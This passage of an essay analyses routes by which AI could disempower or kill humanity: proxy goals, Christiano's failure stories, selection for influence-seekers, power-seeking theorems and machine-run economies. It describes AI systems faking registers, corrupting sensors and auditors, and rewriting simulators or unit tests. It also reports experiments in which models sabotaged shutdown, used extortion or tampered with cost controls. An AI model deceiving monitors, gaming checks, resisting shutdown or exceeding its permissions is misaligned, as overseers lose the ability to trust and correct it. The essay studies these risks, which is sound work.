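An obvious remedy is to add human survival to the goal. Survival is easier to measure than freedom or happiness, and one commenter on Otto Barten's post suggested that humanity might survive losing control for this reason, though in conditions nobody would choose.

In the land example, let the system gain one extra point for each living person on a register, up to 100. When 20 units of farmland remain, turning one more over to machines would add about 0.6 units of output and cost five points, so the system keeps feeding everyone. Its total score is 189.4. (Without the limit of 100, the same goal would turn 99 units of land into farms and keep 495 people on them, which is closer to a battery farm than to a rescue.)

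But the score depends on the register, which is only a proxy for living people. If the system can fake the entries, it can keep the points and use the land that would have fed people. The machinery that deceives the inspectors also takes up land, however. If it takes 30 units, feeding people uses less land and the system has no reason to cheat. If it takes 5 units, the system can use the other 95 for production and reach a total of 197.5. The count protects people only while faking it takes more land than feeding them, which here means more than 20 units. The land needed to feed each person can't fall below what human bodies require, but the land needed for deception shrinks as the machines improve.

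The chance of being caught greatly changes this calculation. If people would switch the system off on discovering the fraud, leaving it with a score of zero, a chance of discovery just over 4% would make honesty the better policy, even when faking takes only 5 units. Most of the protection therefore comes from people's ability to check the register and act on what they find, and a disempowered population has lost at least the ability to act.

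### How much a safe goal would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much information about human wishes a goal would have to contain to leave out nothing important. They consider goals that reward outcomes regardless of the actions that produced them, and a system that knows its environment well enough to find the highest-scoring outcome.

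Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. An untrained humanoid robot moving at random will fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal with full competence would rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call a result catastrophic if its value to people falls below a threshold set somewhere between these two cases. A catastrophe in this sense can be well short of extinction, since it may only mean that people would have been better off with the untrained robot.

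With true value measured on a scale from −1 to 1, their main theorem is that a goal can avoid catastrophe on average only if

information in the goal, in bits ≥ (1/p) × D(v, w), where D(v, w) = v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w)).

Here v is the safety threshold. The number w is the average true value that a competent system achieves with the best goal chosen without any knowledge of people's wishes, plus half the standard deviation of that value. The number p is the chance that a capable system could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. A small p makes the requirement larger because the first choices will usually be impossible, so the goal must rank a long list of fallback outcomes correctly.

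The size of the requirement depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. If v is 0.5, w is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, D is about 4 and the goal needs about 4 billion bits. That is half a gigabyte, which developers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues arrive at far larger amounts for a coding agent because a full record of one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

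The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This isn't true of human judgments, since a person who objects to poisoning one river will object to poisoning the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of outcomes, where knowing the value of one member reveals the value of the rest, and argue that the requirement could remain enormous. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. The paper makes a good case that patching a goal one fault at a time will not make it safe for an extremely capable maximizer, but it doesn't establish that a safe goal is unattainable.

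Their example is closer to present technology than Hobson's frozen planet. A utility company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs its power grid, and rewards it for keeping outages low and passing regular safety simulations. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down parts of the grid when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. To keep passing the simulations, it rewrites the simulator. The agent's record improves until the grid suffers a catastrophic blackout.

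Marklund and colleagues compare the rewritten simulator with recent reports of coding agents that modified unit tests, the short checks that a program has to pass, to improve their benchmark results. These cases show that a system can learn to tamper with the measure when the real task is harder, but they are not evidence of an unlimited goal, because an agent gains nothing more once the altered test passes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known examples of this kind are benign, and that developers usually stop training early and then deploy a system whose parameters no longer change. Such a system is not explicitly maximising anything while in use, though whether it might behave as if it were is an open question.

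The paper also has a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information in the goal, however small, there is a goal and a degree of optimisation that together leave people better off than they were without the system, as long as luck makes some uninformed strategies turn out better than others. The best result in the table for the recommendation website is also in the middle. But someone would have to stop there, and the competition Kosoy describes rewards whoever goes a little further.

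### The sensory window

Whether a proxy protects people depends on how much of the world it covers and how hard it is to fool. Clarke and Sammy Martin describe all the camera feeds, human ratings and statistics that feed into a system's goal as a sensory window. Training favours systems that make these inputs look good. If the window covers much of the world and is hard to tamper with, the easiest way to do that may be to improve the world.

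Christiano later wrote a second story about what happens when tampering becomes easier. AI systems run factories, choose investments and design weapons. People can no longer follow why these systems act as they do, so they judge them by results. Early failures are embarrassing but fixable. An AI financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report strong earnings for a quarter in which it earned nothing. In a war game, defensive drones let the enemy take a city, but they corrupt the communications so that everything there appears to be fine.

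People respond sensibly to each of these. They penalise any result later found to be fraudulent, audit the auditors, and watch every camera with a hundred others. For years this works, and people become healthier and richer. But machines build the new sensors, and other machines judge whether they are reliable. When people investigate a warning, one kind of AI auditor always reports that nothing is wrong, and a more suspicious kind always reports a problem that it cannot demonstrate in terms people understand. Eventually machines break into the sensors or destroy them too fast for anyone to detect. They seize the data centres and permanently fill the records with perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and the surviving humans, if there are any, have no power left.

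Christiano did not offer this story as a forecast. Compared with what he expected, the alignment problem in it is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. The world goes from slightly strange to unrecognisable in about three years, which he thought a little fast. A slower change would leave people more time to solve the problem.

Clarke and Martin compare the two stories by the size of the window. In Part I it is so large and well defined that killing everyone without the deaths showing in it might be too difficult, and they give roughly even odds that the systems leave some humans alone. In the second story the window is narrower, so less capable systems can manipulate what appears in it and people lose control sooner. People would probably also see more and worse accidents beforehand, because more kinds of harm fall outside the window. Andrew Critch's "Production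 Web", in which companies' systems maximise output and ignore human approval altogether, has the narrowest window of the three.

Christiano's descriptions do not fit this ranking very well. Part I has crude proxies, such as reported crime and paper wealth, whereas people in the second story have cameras everywhere. The two outcomes differ more clearly in how hard honesty is for the system compared with fraud, as in the land example. Even a thousand cameras give little protection if the system can take them all over more easily than it can keep people alive.

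More accidents might frighten people into stopping in time. But Clarke and Martin warn that quick repairs could hide a deeper fault until the systems are more powerful, and that accidents could damage the institutions people would need for a response. A system that could foresee being switched off after an accident might avoid causing one until it was too strong to stop.

### Whether people would notice the killing

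In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that badly specified goals alone were unlikely to lead to mass killing, because human raters would reject any video that showed it. He worried more about systems whose goals are unrelated to the measure used to train them.

Carl Shulman replied by quoting Christiano's earlier work. A system trained to produce acceptable videos can either improve the world or control what reaches the camera. Controlling the camera's input is often easier, because a convincing picture has to satisfy far fewer constraints than a real improvement. People could spot the tampering if they understood every step of a plan, but they will not understand complicated plans. Even a system with only human-level ability could help an outside attacker corrupt the camera, or copy itself to another server to organise the attack.

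Christiano accepted that this could happen eventually but expected it to happen late, because most ways of corrupting a sensor pass through intermediate stages that leave hints. A weaker AI system could recognise these and give the plan a low score. Not every company would have to be careful, as long as people had some well-behaved systems to defend them against the others. The disagreement came partly from different expectations about how well people would handle alignment. Christiano thought they would most likely solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the most likely failures were near misses in which people had at least dealt with the obvious dangers. Someone who expects people to do badly will picture a much more complete failure.

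The argument about hints works only if monitors can understand what they see. In the comments under Clarke's post, Shah pointed out that researchers can inspect the inside of an AI system far more easily than a human brain, and expected AI systems to communicate in ordinary language while people could still prevent a failure. A commenter called Ofer replied that it is easier to work out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, partly because one can ask the editor. Shah expected AI systems to replace individual workers while failure was still preventable, and agreed that a single system replacing a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution was. Shah thought that by the time such a system existed, people would probably be far past the point where they could influence the future.

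Christiano's defence is therefore strongest early on, when people need it least. Systems are then weak enough for monitors to follow and for people to switch off, so a small risk of discovery deters fraud. Later, the monitors have to be as sophisticated as the systems they watch, and people can judge the monitors only by their results, as in Christiano's second story.

The version of this route that one commenter under Barten's post considered central does not require anyone to hide anything. Most species that die out do so because a stronger species has changed their surroundings, as happened to the beetles in the drained marsh. In this account, humans gradually lose real power while appearing to keep it, until they cannot prevent their own extinction. The AI systems carry on with other activities, which eventually use up or alter something people need to survive.

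Barten replied that people have also exterminated on purpose, citing the eradication of smallpox and genocide. He argued that when two sides compete for resources and the weaker can still fight back, the stronger tends to attack it directly, as loggers would shoot orangutans that raided their camp. He therefore expected open conflict if AI systems became only slightly stronger than humanity, and human deaths as a side effect if they became much stronger. People would certainly notice an open conflict. In the commenter's version, they could also watch and fully understand the whole process, but this would not change the outcome.

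## Systems selected for gaining influence

Part II of *What failure looks like* describes influence-seeking systems with goals that nobody gave them. Paul Christiano worried about these more than about maximizers, which harm people while pursuing an assigned goal. He also sees influence-seeking in organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, so the argument doesn't depend on the details of any one technology.

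### How training could pick out influence-seekers

Training tries out different strategies, which researchers call policies. Some policies simply do the task. Others might do it because they expect a good score to help them get something else they want. In Christiano's example, a policy wants paperclips in the very long run and reasons that it needs good scores to get them, so it scores well and training keeps it. The scores don't distinguish it from a policy that just wants to do the job.

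Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. Influence helps with many goals, while developers intend only one narrow goal, so most policies picked at random would probably seek influence. Training instead makes small changes to policies that already work, and a system may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough for scheming to improve its score. But its grasp of the goal might still be imperfect at that stage, and once it became cleverer, a slightly stronger drive for influence could raise its score as much as a slightly better understanding of the goal. Christiano found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

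If developers respond by giving responsibility only to systems that seem honest and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best way to gain influence, and influence-seeking systems learn to do it. Christiano calls such countermeasures "immune systems" and argues that they work only while the suppressor understands more than the system it is trying to suppress. Once AI systems can outthink people, people have to automate the supervision as well, and training the supervisors can also select for influence-seeking.

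Influence-seeking systems stay useful until they would gain more influence from a breakdown than from continuing to serve well. Occasional visible failures alert people to the danger before then. But a society that is good at catching small failures may never experience a medium-sized one, and without that shock it may not agree to an expensive remedy.

None of this requires a system to maximise the goal that people assigned to it. A commenter, John Maxwell, assumed it did when he offered as a counterexample an AI system that had learned to collect power-ups in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. He argued that if a goal of collecting power-ups led a system to seek influence, the boat should have finished the race properly so that its operators would trust it and leave it running. Christiano replied that he worried mainly about influence-seeking that emerges within a system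 through selection, and at the lowest level by chance, rather than about systems that start from an assigned goal and work out that power would help. A police system of this sort might not have good crime figures as a goal at all. It need not maximise its influence either, because a modest but lasting tendency to gain more than its rivals is enough.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that the resources of ordinary systems grow at a rate g and those of influence-seekers at g + r. (Resources here could be computing power, money or contracts.) The odds, meaning the influence-seekers' resources divided by everyone else's, then follow

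odds after t years = starting odds × exp(rt).

The general growth rate g cancels out, so influence-seekers gain share in both booms and slumps. If they start with one part in a million, their odds have to grow a millionfold for them to hold half of everything. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so this takes 13.8/r years.

| Growth advantage r | From one in a million to half | From one in a thousand to half | From half to 99% |
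|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 276 years | 138 years | 92 years |
| 20% a year | 69 years | 35 years | 23 years |
| 100% a year | 14 years | 7 years | 5 years |

The initial rarity of influence-seekers protects people much less than one might expect, because a type that starts a thousand times rarer needs only twice as long to reach the same share. Their growth is also hard to notice, because at a 5% advantage they hold less than 1% of resources for the first 184 of the 276 years.

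A 5% advantage would still hardly matter in a gradual failure that takes a few decades. On that timescale, selection among systems already in use is dangerous only if the advantage or the starting share is large. Either is possible, because software can multiply much faster than companies or animals, and developers run many copies of a single model, so a tendency that emerges in one training run could enter the economy with a large share.

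If supervision reduces the influence-seekers' growth by c, through detection, punishment and the effort of hiding, the odds grow at r − c. With an advantage of 5%, supervision that reduces their growth by 3 percentage points a year stretches the 276 years to 691, but the outcome is the same. They decline only if c exceeds r. Even then they may not disappear, because training can keep producing new ones. If 0.1% of ordinary systems turned into influence-seekers each year, and supervision left influence-seekers at a net disadvantage of 1% a year, their share would settle at 10%. A net disadvantage of 10% would bring the share down to 1%.

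Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested that a system that schemes for influence may need more computation than one that simply does its job. Developers who train systems to use less computation would then weed out some schemers by accident, even without supervising them. Kulveit thought something similar helps to stabilise human minds, in which patterns of thought also tend to grow and take control, but did not know whether it would work at any scale. It probably works best for narrow systems. Scheming would add a lot of computation to a program that reads X-rays, but less to a system that runs a company, which already has to predict what customers, rivals and regulators will do.

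### Whether influential systems would risk a catastrophe

Richard Ngo objects that the most influential systems have the most to lose and would police one another. He bases this on a comparison with heads of government. If every world leader launched a coup at the same moment, the world might not recover, but this is not likely, because the leaders have no way to commit to a common plan that would still hold afterwards.

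Wei Dai answered with the example of the Chinese Warlord Era of the early 20th century, when many military commanders became warlords without any especially strong mechanism of that sort. Dai thinks the leaders of rich democracies refrain from coups because they see nothing they could do afterwards that would be better than using the power they already have. AI systems might see many better options. They could seize human property in the confusion, and humans might give them extra powers to deal with the emergency.

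Ngo replied that systems about as powerful as today's companies would find it hard to cause a catastrophe while others opposed them, but systems as powerful as countries would find it fairly easy. He thought AI would probably reach that point if alignment remained unsolved. But he was unsure, because the outcome also depends on whether attack is easier than defence, how many powerful systems are aligned and how willing the rest are to gamble.

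Dai also mentioned an alternative in which influence-seekers expect to gain control of most of the universe anyway and see no reason to provoke a crisis. Dai considered this almost as bad, since humanity would lose nearly all the resources it might have had. But humans would be much more likely to survive alongside a patient influence-seeker than an anxious one. The warlords are a limited guide here too. They show that many commanders can break with a government without a binding agreement, but they needed peasants to feed their armies and pay taxes, so they had reason to keep the population alive.

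### How people would die

An influence-seeker can gain power without killing anyone, and Christiano describes bloodless takeovers in which the systems stay within the law or rely on manipulation. In his more violent version, the cascade of automation failures, frightened people make matters worse as the usual incentives break down. Water, food deliveries and hospitals could all stop at once. Almost everyone involved in an ordinary blackout wants the power back on, but here the most capable systems left may gain more by withholding repairs or trading them for control. Ngo later reread the scenario, found it too vague and lowered his confidence in it, because it does not specify what the failing systems are doing or what separates recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones.

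People could also die in a war between AI systems. Tobias Baumann, another commenter, thought that conflict and failures of cooperation among AI systems were potentially serious dangers in their own right. Two factions that both prefer peace may still arm against each other, and either may attack because it misjudges its chances. Power stations, ports and farmland would be targets or would lie in the path of the fighting. Human armies have some reason to avoid radioactive fallout and engineered diseases, which can harm their own side, but machines have much less. Rivalry between AI systems would protect humans only while each side needed them as allies or workers.

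AI systems might also kill people deliberately. Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's wording had led readers, including a journalist at Vox, to imagine humans becoming irrelevant without any robot armies. Shulman thought that AI systems seeking power would fight humans whenever fighting brought them more power, and that by then every effective army would consist of machines. Christiano agreed that he had understated the destruction. But he expected humans to lose before machines could defeat a united humanity in open war, because machines would have easier ways to win. Generals might give an order that nobody carries out, and their attempts to respond might fail for the same reason. Vanessa Kosoy imagined a takeover mostly by persuasion, with killing as an afterthought once machines could replace human physical labor. Much of the violence might be between humans, and people might agree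 to a "voluntary" euthanasia without understanding what it meant.

The motive for killing humans changes over the course of such a takeover. At first, humans can obstruct it. After the AI systems win, humans could still try to regain control or build a rival AI, so the systems might kill them to keep power. This motive fades as humans become harmless, and it gives little reason to hunt down people who could never pose a threat. A system that seeks the resources those people live on would still have a reason to kill them.

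### Rapacious expansion

Rapacious influence-seeking takes any resource within reach, including those that humans need to live. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) studied where such competition leads in an extreme setting, space colonisation. In his model, small craft called seeds land at "oases" such as stars, build up colonies and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that whoever arrives first keeps an oasis, that colonists differ in their values and can act on them, and that the process has gone on for a long time. If a colony launches N seeds, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the journey, each colony at the frontier has on average G = N/A successors. The colonists at the front are those who choose the distance x between colonies and the time T between generations to maximise the speed x/T while keeping G at 1 or more.

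Colonies at the front put nearly all their resources into spreading, because a colony that keeps some back for comfort or art launches fewer seeds or launches them later, and others reach the next star first. Each colony grows enormously, but losses in transit are just as large, so on average only one of all the seeds from an oasis founds a new colony. The colonists don't have to want this result, since those who want something else fall behind.

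Hanson's model has mixed implications for anyone living where the expansion begins. In two cases, Hanson shows that colonists should wait to launch seeds until growth at home has slowed, which suggests that they would exploit their own solar system thoroughly first. But any stragglers hurry after the frontier and leave large amounts of resources unused, so an expansion can pass some places by.

The result also depends on there being no authority that could restrain the frontier. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but on larger scales they compete with little coordination. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations.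 Craft that crossed very long distances would need only a few generations, although competition might still push their makers towards faster and more wasteful methods.

In a talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates two problems that people often confuse. In one, everyone would prefer a slower race, so an agreement can help them all. The other is "locusts", Carlsmith's name for agents that want to grow and consume as fast as possible and have no further use for what they take. No agreement will restrain locusts, because they don't want to slow down. A locust might willingly burn up a galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next one. Carlsmith adds that decent values may bring other handicaps, such as an unwillingness to lie or steal. The need to protect frail biological humans could be another, since an opponent could easily attack them. The usual remedy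 is to stop locusts from arising or growing, but Carlsmith also finds the degree of control this would take frightening.

Shulman has argued that an expander with decent values could spread through space almost as fast as one that cared only about spreading. A probe bound for another star has to carry vast amounts of stored knowledge anyway, and an instruction to create good lives once the expansion is over might add a billionth to it. If the extra load slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over 10 billion light-years. Shulman also expects selection to have less scope than in biology, because computers can compare copies and correct errors, and because the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go.

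This is a good answer to the idea that competition must eliminate every other value from the winners, but it is less comforting for people who are alive when the competition begins. Instructions for later kindness take up only a little memory, while a living population needs land, air and protection from the first day, when every competitor wants the same nearby resources. An expander could value human life, put off acting on that value, and have no humans left by the time it stopped competing. Much then depends on whether a protector can defend what it has. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that defence has perhaps an 80% chance of beating attack in space, but gave no calculation.

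### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers argue that almost any capable system would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in 2021. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, collects a reward R in each, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state s is

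Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the discounted total that the best policy can collect from s onwards, and E averages over the rewards the agent might have. Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options tend to have more power, and that moving towards more options tends to be the best choice. A simplified example shows why. An agent can shut down for good, or stay on and pick one of three permanent states. If someone assigns four different rewards to these four states at random, shutdown gets the highest only a quarter of the time. In all other cases the agent does better by staying on.

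In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that results like this fall far short of predicting a catastrophe. An agent may not pursue power even when power would help it reach its goal, and an agent that does pursue power may not want enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorem mostly concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would then accumulate resources at the expense of others.

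Thorstad also offers a counterexample called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's way of counting, most agents should tend to enter Dreamland and stay there, so adding it would be a simple way to remove the danger. Defenders could answer that a sophisticated agent would recognise what Dreamland is for and treat it much like being shut down. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do, which undermines the original result too. Thorstad's more basic complaint is that shuffling an agent's rewards reveals little about the agent. For example, many possible sets of values favour robbing an old lady, but that doesn't mean someone who helps her across the street is merely lucky not to have one of them.

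In the earlier paper, Thorstad adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, although designers' choices are what matters. The theorems also describe agents that are clever enough to overpower humanity but too crude to respond to the reasons against it. One model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, comes close to a theorem about rapacity. Its agent drains resources from any region it does not care about if it can use them better elsewhere. The threat to humans depends on whether the agent cares about the region where they live, which the mathematics cannot determine.

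These criticisms weaken one of Christiano's reasons for concern, that a wide variety of goals favour influence, because this claim also counts possible goals instead of likely ones. They weaken the selection argument less, because it requires only a few influence-seekers and a lasting advantage. But Thorstad's point about degree applies to it too. A system can outgrow its rivals without killing anyone, so the case for extinction requires that ruthless systems outgrow restrained ones. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect all living people with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. That is weak evidence here, since an influence-seeking system would give the same answer.

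### What tests of current models have found

Results of experiments on whether AI models seek power vary widely with the experiment's design. In some well-known tests from 2025, models placed in fictional companies used extortion and leaked information, and models working on simple maths tasks often sabotaged a shutdown. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that a model may treat such a scenario as role-play or notice that it is a test, and that later analysis traced much of the shutdown resistance to ambiguous instructions.

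Their own experiment gave ten models seven ordinary computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one job, the model had to preserve a training run before cost controls ended it, and could either request an extension or tamper with the controls. Most versions of the jobs forbade the shortcut. The models took it in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of those 86 runs. They took the shortcut in 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. When the experimenters blocked the official route, the overall rate rose by 15.7 percentage points, but telling models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The models seem to have taken the shortcut more to finish the job than to gain influence.

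Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put seven leading models in charge of a simulated computer system and checked whether they took more than the work required. For example, a model asked to set up secure remote access might also add its own key so it could get back in later. In some runs, the researchers warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. After correcting for bias in the AI judges, they estimated rates of power-seeking between 0 and about 5%, depending on the model. When prompts explicitly asked for power-seeking, the judges caught every case, so the judges were probably not missing crude attempts. Specification gaming, in which a system satisfies a test without doing what the test was for, was more pronounced, as was resistance to changes in the model's goals.

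A rate of a few per cent is far above the one in a million used in the earlier arithmetic, but the two are not comparable because the tests count actions. A model that takes a forbidden shortcut in one job out of twenty may have no lasting goal of gaining influence. Selection also depends on how such behaviour affects a model's spread. Crude power-seeking is at a disadvantage because a customer who discovers an unauthorised key will probably switch to another supplier. Gaming a test, however, can raise the scores developers use to choose models. The tests reveal least about a system that is clever enough to behave well under observation. But if influence-seeking develops gradually, clumsy attempts should come before clever ones, and these experiments found few clumsy attempts.

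## An economy that stops supplying humans

People could also die out in an economy whose machines have no unlimited goals and don't tend to seek influence. Most people today eat because they can sell their work, or because they depend on someone who can. If machines did all the work, food would go to whoever could still pay for it, and humans might not be able to.

### The Production Web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told the best-known story of this kind, the "Production Web", in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the story, technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow and staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly, and firms that keep human managers fall behind. The most automated firms close deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with one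 another. Eventually, firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities form a network with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, and the network needs nothing from outside. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

For a while people do very well. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because the test under competition law is whether consumers are worse off. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and pay one another in digital currencies that are hard for auditors to trace. Even their directors cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is badly wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them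 for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, so less and less of what they do benefits humans. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines don't, until humans die out.

Critch retells the story with some steps changed. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Each version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever takes the next step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, restraining a single company would achieve little if its rivals carried on.

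*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes the last stage in more detail. In its scenario, robots have legal rights and have become the main producers, consumers and voters. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels pays better than farming it. People protest, but they have no economic or political influence, and machines kill those who turn to violence. Most of the others starve within a few years after the world abandons agriculture, although nobody set out to kill humanity.

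### How necessities could run short

In both stories people cannot match the machines' bids for land. In their account of absolute disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues explain that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, which could become unaffordable for people even while the economy produced more of almost everything else. If machines also used these resources more efficiently, owners of fields and power stations would earn more by supplying machines than by supplying people.

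Supply chains that serve humans might also decay. Kulveit and colleagues expect resource-intensive goods to become expensive first, and necessities to disappear from sale later. Entertainment could stay abundant even if food ran short, because AI could produce it cheaply. A shrinking human share of total spending would not be enough to cause this. If people made 0.1% of all purchases in an economy a thousand times larger than today's, they would still spend as much as the whole world does now, and businesses would have reason to supply them. Supply would fail if human spending fell too low in absolute terms to keep a port or a fertiliser plant open, or if machines needed the same inputs and outbid humans for them.

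People might also be too slow to take part in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues imagine financial markets that move too fast for human traders, and an economy too complex for anyone to regulate sensibly. Shareholders would then have to trust AI agents to manage their shares. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell agreed that human workers would be hard to fit into production designed for machines. Even if a human were the cheapest choice for one step in ten, a slow or unreliable step could spoil the whole product.

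### A condition for survival

People can pay for their survival, on average, as long as

s × Y / N > p,

where Y is the world's yearly output, s is the share of it that humans receive, N is the number of humans and p is what it costs to keep one person alive for a year. Today s is 1, since all income goes to people, either as wages or as returns on what they own. Output per head is about 14,000 dollars.

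If output grows 1,000-fold while the human share of it falls to 0.1%, the two changes cancel, and people still receive an average of $14,000 each. If subsistence costs $700 today, its price would have to rise 20-fold before the average person could no longer afford it.

The figure of 14,000 dollars is fairly solid, since it is a world output of about 115 trillion dollars divided among 8.2 billion people. The figure of 700 dollars is rougher. It is close to the World Bank's old line for extreme poverty, 1.90 dollars a day, which the Bank has since raised to 3 dollars, or about 1,100 a year. Using the new line would cut the margin from 20 times to about 13. However, poverty lines are adjusted for local prices, and world income per head adjusted the same way is a little over 20,000 dollars, which brings the margin back to nearly 20.

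A twentyfold rise could easily happen in an economy that had grown 1,000-fold. In a common economic model, landowners receive a fixed share of output, so the rent on each hectare rises as fast as output does. Suppose this share is 5% and 35 of the 700 dollars pay for the use of land. After 1,000-fold growth, the 35 dollars would become 35,000, and anyone with only the average income would starve, even if no other price rose.

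| Situation | Income per head | Cost of subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $14,000 | $700 |
| Output up 1,000-fold, human share 0.1%, prices unchanged | $14,000 | $700 |
| The same, with land rents up 1,000-fold | $14,000 | $35,665 |
| The same, but food needs only a tenth of the land | $14,000 | $4,165 |
| Land rents up 1,000-fold, humans own all the land and nothing else | $700,000 | $35,665 |

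The fourth row shows that better farming could save people, if the machines or their owners had a reason to develop it. The last row shows that owning land reverses the result. If humans own all the land, their share of output cannot fall below the 5% that land earns, and they grow rich from the same rise in rents that would starve a tenant. They could survive on a little over 5% of the world's land if they divided it equally. A family that owned only the plot that fed it would also be safe, because it could eat the harvest whatever its price.

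These are averages, and incomes are unequal. People who own nothing could starve while the average person lived comfortably, and some landowners could still live in luxury after the average had fallen far below subsistence. Extinction requires that even the richest humans become unable to feed themselves, which is much harder to bring about than the deaths of people without property.

### Keeping the land

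Many people own little to begin with. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% hold no shares. The poorer half keep about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their homes. Automation would add little to the value of a cheap house, because most of that value comes from the building and from having other people nearby. Yet the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Many families can still afford land that could feed people in a machine economy, though few have any reason to buy it now.

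People who own land could lose it through ordinary sales. A family that mortgaged its plot to pay for medical treatment, and then lost it, would probably never be able to buy another. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* mentions that cash payments from the state could be protected by limiting borrowing against them, as American law already does for social security. A similar rule could stop people from selling the land they grow their food on.

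Land taxes could ruin people or feed them, depending on the rate and who receives the revenue. Someone who owns exactly the plot that feeds them, with 14,000 dollars of other income and 665 dollars of other expenses, could pay at most 38% of the plot's market rent in tax. Many economists like land taxes because they don't discourage production, so a government of machines might adopt a higher rate without meaning any harm. But a tax of just over 5% on all land rents, divided equally among humans, could feed everyone, even if machines owned every hectare.

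University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek argues in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a December 2025 lecture, that governments will have to change what they tax in any case. They raise most of their revenue from labour, and would have to shift first to taxing consumption and eventually the accumulation of AI capital. The economist Alex Imas, who took part in the interview with Patel, thinks that giving everyone a share of capital would leave people less dependent on whoever holds office than a government cheque would, though it is hard to know which companies to include.

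Property also protects its owners only while somebody enforces their rights. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that people could live off their capital for long in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned all the capital at the start. The essay compares them with the feudal aristocrats, who owned the most valuable asset of the old economy but did not stay in charge during the Industrial Revolution. Most aristocrats survived, however, so the comparison is better evidence for a loss of power than for extinction.

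AI systems might have their own reasons to respect property, particularly if they owned some. Guive Assadi discusses his case for giving them property rights in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026). If taking a human's farm made every other owner feel less secure, AI systems with property would have a reason to leave the farm alone. But a legal system can exclude a whole group without alarming the owners it protects. Humans respect one another's property while taking whatever they like from animals, and this doesn't make human owners feel less secure. So the protection would last only while AI systems saw human owners as members of the same system, and they might stop seeing them that way once humans had nothing to offer it.

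### The dispute over wages

People would not need land or shares if their work still earned enough to live on. Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), gives roughly a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Barnett stresses that he is not forecasting mass starvation, because people may have other income.

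Barnett's argument starts from a standard formula for output,

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1,

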